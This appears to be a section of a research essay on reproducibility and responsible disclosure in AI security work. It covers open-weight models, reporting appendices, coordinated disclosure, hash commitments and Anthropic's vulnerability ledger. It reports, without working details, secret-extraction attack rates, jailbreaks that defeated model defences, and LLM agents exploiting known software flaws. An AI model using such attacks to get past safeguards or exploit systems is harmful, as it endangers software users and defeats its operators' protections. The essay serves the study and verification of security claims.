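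### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot withdraw copies that others have saved. Developers do update these models under the same name, but the main download sites keep earlier versions, each with its own identifier. When Microsoft updated Phi-3 Mini, it published test scores for both versions, labeled by version.

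The identifier alone is still not enough, because people also share compressed copies, and these can differ even at the same level of compression. In the same secret-keeping test, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on one 4-bit copy of CodeLlama and 58% of the time on another from a different distributor. Compression did not always make models weaker: one distributor's most compressed copy of Llama 2 revealed the secret 1.6% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the original. A paper therefore has to state the level of compression, where the copy came from and which software ran it.

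Open-weight models suit claims about how an attack or defence works, because other researchers can rerun the experiment exactly, examine the model's inner workings and test variations. They are a poor substitute when the claim concerns a particular commercial product. In Evertz and colleagues' test, the open models leaked the secret in 6 to 21% of attempts when uncompressed, while GPT-4o leaked it in 0.1 to 1.0%. Estimating GPT-4o's weakness from one of the open models would have overstated it at least sixfold, and perhaps two-hundredfold.

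Authors who want to make a claim about a commercial model can test both that model and an open-weight one. The commercial result supports the claim, while outsiders can still rerun the open-weight test years later to check at least that the attack code works and that the authors scored it as they said.

### What an appendix has to state

Most of the failures in these studies came from information that authors had but left out. Evertz and colleagues list what a language-model paper should report, and Olszewski and colleagues do the same for code. Some conferences also have templates. At one smaller security venue, secartifacts' *Submission instructions* require authors to say which claims the artifact supports, what it needs to run and what risks it poses to evaluators.

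Combined with the failures described above, these recommendations suggest that an outsider would need the following to rerun a result.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claims | Which command produces each table, figure and main number |
| Commercial model | Exact snapshot, how the authors accessed it and on what dates |
| Open-weight model | Source, version identifier, compression, the software that ran it and any further training |
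| Prompts | Full text, including hidden instructions to the model, and how the code fills in any blanks |
| Settings | Randomness and length limits for answers, and any processing of the answers afterwards |
| Scoring | Attempts per case, what counts as success, who or what judges, and the judge's error rate on a sample checked by hand |
| Data | Exact version, how the authors prepared it and which cases they used for training and testing |
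| Software and hardware | Version of every package, preferably in a ready-made container, plus equipment, running time and cost |
| Records | The model's answer and the verdict for every attempt |
| Omissions | What the authors have not released, and why |

A container packages a program with the other software it needs, so later updates to that software do not break it. A container cannot preserve a commercial model that runs on the company's own computers. For experiments on such models, the saved answers matter most, because outsiders can still rescore them after the model is no longer available.

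The appendix should also state how close a rerun must come to count as a success. Olszewski and colleagues' 5% margin was reasonable for a survey of hundreds of papers, but it does not suit every measure. A detector with a reported accuracy of 99% would pass with 94% on a rerun, despite making about six times as many mistakes. For an attack success rate, the same margin can be far too strict. Suppose a paper reports 16.11% from 1,000 attempts, and an outsider repeats the experiment perfectly on the same snapshot. The margin is only 0.8 percentage points (5% of 16.11%), but the standard error of the difference between the two runs is about 1.6 points, so the rerun would fall outside the margin about six times in ten by chance. A margin of 3.2 points either way would let 95% of faithful reruns pass.

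An accepted USENIX Security paper can have at most 20 pages, including references and appendices, and reviewers do not have to read optional appendices. Long prompts, package lists and logs therefore belong in the artifact, with a permanent link from the paper. Authors can easily test the artifact by giving the link to a colleague who did not work on the project and asking them to reproduce one number from the paper.

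## Withholding dangerous details while supporting the claim

An appendix that gives the exact prompts, the working code and the name of the vulnerable product lets outsiders rerun an attack to check the claim, but it may also let criminals carry out the attack. Authors therefore withhold some of these details, at least for a while, and readers have to decide how much of the claim to believe in the meantime.

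### Coordinated disclosure

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they first tell the people who can fix the flaw and publish after an agreed delay. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days.

Google's Project Zero team first sends the vendor a detailed technical description of the flaw. Within about a week, under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, it publicly names the vendor and the product and gives the report date and the 90-day deadline. If the vendor releases a fix by then, the team publishes its full report 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, according to Google Project Zero (2019), it publishes at the deadline. For example, if the team reports a flaw on 1 March and the vendor fixes it on 10 April, the details come out on 10 May. Without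 a fix, they come out on 30 May.

The early notice gives an attacker little useful information, but outsiders learn that a claim exists and when they will be able to check it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists several reports that the team sent to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Some findings can be published without delay. In July 2026, Anthropic described two new cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other works only on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic had nobody to warn before publishing.

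### When the flaw is in a model

Researchers who give a vendor 90 days before publishing assume that it can repair the flaw. Once the vendor has changed the faulty code, the old attack fails, and anyone can confirm that. A jailbreak usually doesn't come from faulty code. The developer can train the model to refuse the reported prompts, or add a filter that blocks them, but a reworded prompt may still work. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve of the language-model defences they tested. Researchers who wait for a complete repair may therefore never publish, but if they publish after 90 days, they may be giving readers a working attack.

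Waiting 30 days after a fix to publish the details also makes less sense for models. When a developer changes a model on its own servers, every customer gets the change at once. Nobody can change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so waiting does not protect those users. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. The finder then has to tell all of them, and one company's fix may reveal the attack before the others have fixed their models.

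Partial fixes make a finding harder to check, because the original attack may no longer work by the time the details are published. Researchers can reduce this problem by having someone independent run the attack before they report it.

### The missing prompt

Authors sometimes withhold details even when the flaws are already public. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known software flaws. The researchers published the agent's general design but withheld its prompt.

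The set contained 15 flaws, so 87% means 13 of them. All were in software whose code is public, and Fang and colleagues left out flaws they could not reproduce. They gave the agent the public description of each flaw and counted the flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. The success rate over all attempts was 40%. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited one of the 15 flaws. Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions.

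For 13 successes in 15, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 96%. The formula assumes that the flaws were a random sample, but they were not.

Fang and colleagues withheld their 1,056-token prompt, citing ethical reasons, but offered to supply it on request. Many organisations are slow to install patches, so a ready-made tool for exploiting known flaws could have done real damage. But Fang and colleagues also stress that the agent was easy to build, needing only 91 lines of code. A criminal could use any prompt that works, while an outsider needs the original to reproduce the 87% result.

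Without the original prompt, outsiders could still try to replicate the result with their own. If their agent exploited only three of the flaws, Fang and colleagues could reply that the original prompt was better, and nobody could tell who was right.

The paper also appears to contain an error, which readers could check with the logs. Without the descriptions, the agent identified the right flaw in 33.3% of cases, or five of the 15. For the 11 flaws published after the model's training data ended, Fang and colleagues report 55.6%. No whole number out of 11 comes to 55.6%, but five out of nine does, so they may have divided by the wrong total.

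*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% figure in a passage that doesn't mention the number of flaws or the five attempts.

Later work has made the general claim easy to believe, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in 2024. ExploitGym is a far larger test than this study, and newer models have built much harder attacks. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos Preview picked 40 promising cases from a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote working attacks for more than half of them.

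### Hash commitments

A researcher can prove that a report existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone. Call the secret report *m*. The researcher picks a long random string *r*, runs the two through a hash function *H* and publishes the result:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

A researcher can use a hash commitment to commit to a report without revealing it. The researcher runs the report, *m*, and a random value, *r*, through a hash function and publishes the result, *c*. Nobody can feasibly work back from *c* to the report. After the flaw is repaired, the researcher publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can run the function again to check whether it gives *c*. A commenter in a forum thread on Google's *Policy and Disclosure* described this as an old habit among people who look for software flaws, and called Project Zero's early notices a big company's version of it.

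The random string matters when the secret is easy to guess. Suppose *m* is just the name of a vulnerable product. An attacker could hash the names of 10,000 products in a fraction of a second and look for the one that matches. With *r* included, the attacker would have to guess *r* too.

The researcher cannot later replace the report with a better one, because both would need the same hash. With SHA3-224, a standard hash function, finding two documents with the same hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts. A computer making a trillion attempts a second would need more than 100 trillion years.

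A matching hash shows that the text has not changed since the commitment, but the text may have been wrong from the start. Authors can also choose which commitments to open. Someone could commit to a hundred guesses about which products have flaws, open the three that turned out to be right and never mention the others. Readers can catch this only if they can see all hundred hashes, so authors should list every commitment and account for each one.

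Outsiders also need a reason to trust the date of a hash. An author who posts one on their own website could add it in June and label it March. A hash printed in an arXiv preprint is safer, because authors cannot back-date the preprint.

### Fifteen sealed reports

Anthropic made hash commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model to the public but offered it to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the number at roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

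A restricted release keeps a model away from most attackers, but also from most people who might check claims about it. Anthropic has since widened access. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers of one of the company's security products could use the model's successor.

On the day of the original announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the team described only a few and admitted that this made some claims hard to verify.

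The team could describe a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker take over a server from anywhere on the internet. FreeBSD had fixed it, so outsiders could examine both the flaw and the repair. The team also explained in detail two attacks that the model had written for Linux flaws patched more than a year earlier. Old flaws are a safe way to demonstrate an ability, but they may have appeared in the model's training data. In a few other cases, the model had referred to published instructions for the attack it was supposed to devise.

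For the remaining flaws, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes, each of either a report on a flaw or the code that exploits it. They don't mention adding a random string to stop people from guessing the contents, but a long technical document is very hard to guess anyway. They concede that the hashes don't prove anything about the contents and that the files "could be empty". They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

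On 17 July, the post still showed all 15 as hashes. Anthropic would have broken its promise only if it had reported one of the flaws before 4 March, more than a month before the announcement. It is not known whether Anthropic has revealed the details of any of the 15 since then.

### The ledger

In May, Anthropic started a much larger list, a "disclosure ledger" of flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November it contained 7,349 hashes, one for each flaw that the company had reported or planned to report to the software's maintainers.

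Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes a file with the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and Claude's original severity rating. Anyone can download the file, calculate its hash and compare the result with the ledger. If Anthropic later changed the original rating, the hash would no longer match.

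The ledger also makes it easier to notice if Anthropic opens only some entries, because Anthropic has promised never to remove a hash. If it withdraws an unopened entry, the hash stays on the list with a mark. But outsiders cannot see what the withdrawn report contained. Anthropic may have withdrawn it because the flaw was not real, because someone else had already found it, or because an edit gave the report a new hash.

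The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider therefore needs a copy of the ledger saved in June to prove that a commitment existed then.

In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, found in June that ten entries had passed the 90-day deadline unopened. The FreeBSD flaw was missing from the ledger, though Anthropic has since added it. Garrity also quotes two passages from Anthropic's disclosure policy that are hard to reconcile. In one, Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever comes first, while in the other it generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

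Anthropic doesn't say how many of its commitments it has opened. Its November page names the project and the flaw for about 95 entries in the CVE catalogue, a public register of software flaws. A few of these entries refer to the same finding, so Anthropic had revealed at least 90 findings by then, a little over 1% of the ledger.

### What the maintainers confirmed

The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard.

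| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A message on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes the same May totals for reports and patches.

Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports by November, but a response does not mean that they agreed. The 629 patches are better evidence that the flaws are real, since a maintainer has little reason to repair code that works. The patches cover about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. The low share may mean that many reports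 are wrong or unimportant, or that maintainers cannot keep up. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review and warns that these may include false alarms.

The maintainer of one project, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published his assessment of five flaws reported to him. He confirmed one, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Five reports are too few to judge thousands of others.

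Outside firms that Anthropic engaged reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% as real. The confirmed findings include flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity doubted an earlier version of the 94% figure because the ledger then had more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones (202). But some entries may have been withdrawn only because an edit gave them a new hash, so the number of withdrawals does not measure how often the firms were wrong.

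The claims about severity look shakier. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. They calculated that, if this held for the remaining findings, Anthropic had more than a thousand further critical flaws. By November, agreement was still 88%, now over 1,868 cases. That average hides the weakest category. Claude had rated 302 of those flaws as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them:

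170 / 302 ≈ 56%

Most of the agreement came from the much larger number of flaws that both sides rated high, the level below critical. The November comparison also covers only flaws that made it into the ledger. By May, according to eWeek, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 1,094, or 62%.

Maintainers agreed with Claude's severity ratings less than the firms did. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels and maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic explains that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not know. Maintainers may also prefer to play down flaws in their own software. But they know best how people use it, so "thousands of serious flaws" was probably an overstatement by maintainers' standards.

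### Redaction, requests and trusted reviewers

Authors who cannot publish everything can still support a claim in several ways. For example, they can release an appendix with the dangerous parts blacked out. This works well if they leave the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the results visible, and say what kind of material is missing. Readers still have to trust that the authors removed only what was dangerous.

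The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which it is hard to trust a company's decision about what to withhold. Anthropic had Mythos 5, a Claude model, compare a draft of one of its risk reports with the company's internal records. According to the model's review, Anthropic had removed an entire incident, one of the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have described the incident more abstractly. Anthropic published this criticism but not the incident. Mythos 5 is hardly an independent judge of Anthropic, as its review acknowledged, though in this case the review criticized the company.

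Offering material on request, as Fang and colleagues did, keeps it from casual attackers and lets a serious checker see everything. But the authors decide who counts as serious, and a critic may ask without success, as Carlini did with Sabre. A request may also go unanswered because an author has changed jobs, without anyone meaning to hide anything. A university library or a conference could hold the files instead and apply the same conditions to everyone who asks.

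A trusted third party can examine the full material and publish a verdict. Anthropic's outside firms do this for individual flaws, and they can reproduce a flaw without telling the public how it works. Readers would have more reason to trust their verdict if someone other than the company hired them, and the same is true of outside testers of models. Artifact committees are more independent, but they see only what researchers submit.

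If nobody outside the company sees the evidence, readers have to take the company's word for the claim. Anthropic told US congressman Greg Casar that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented three incidents involving its models. Casar replied, in a letter published by his office, that nobody else could evaluate that claim while the company withheld the logs. Blacking out passwords and victims' names would probably remove much of the danger in such logs, and a reviewer could examine the rest in private.

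### Rules and protection for outside researchers

Conferences can require authors to justify what they withhold, as USENIX Security does. A reviewer can weigh the danger of releasing a particular prompt against what readers would lose without it. Ethics review is less predictable, as the disagreements at NeurIPS showed. Conferences also have no control over what a company leaves out of its own reports.

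Researchers who check a company's claims without its cooperation may violate its terms of use, because testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests requires sending it some. The company could close their accounts or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take these steps against researchers who follow certain rules, such as reporting flaws privately before publishing them and leaving other people's data alone.

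A shared reporting channel would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. The finder would send one report, and the channel would pass it to every affected developer and set a single publication date. Companies currently run their own channels. Anthropic, for example, has a public form for reporting security flaws and private programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws in its models and other systems.

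A safe harbour that covers testing but not publication would leave outsiders little better off, because the company could keep the report to itself whether or not it fixed the flaw. Project Zero avoids this with software vendors by setting the disclosure deadline itself. Researchers who test AI models would need the same right to publish after a fixed period, even if they leave out the prompts they used.
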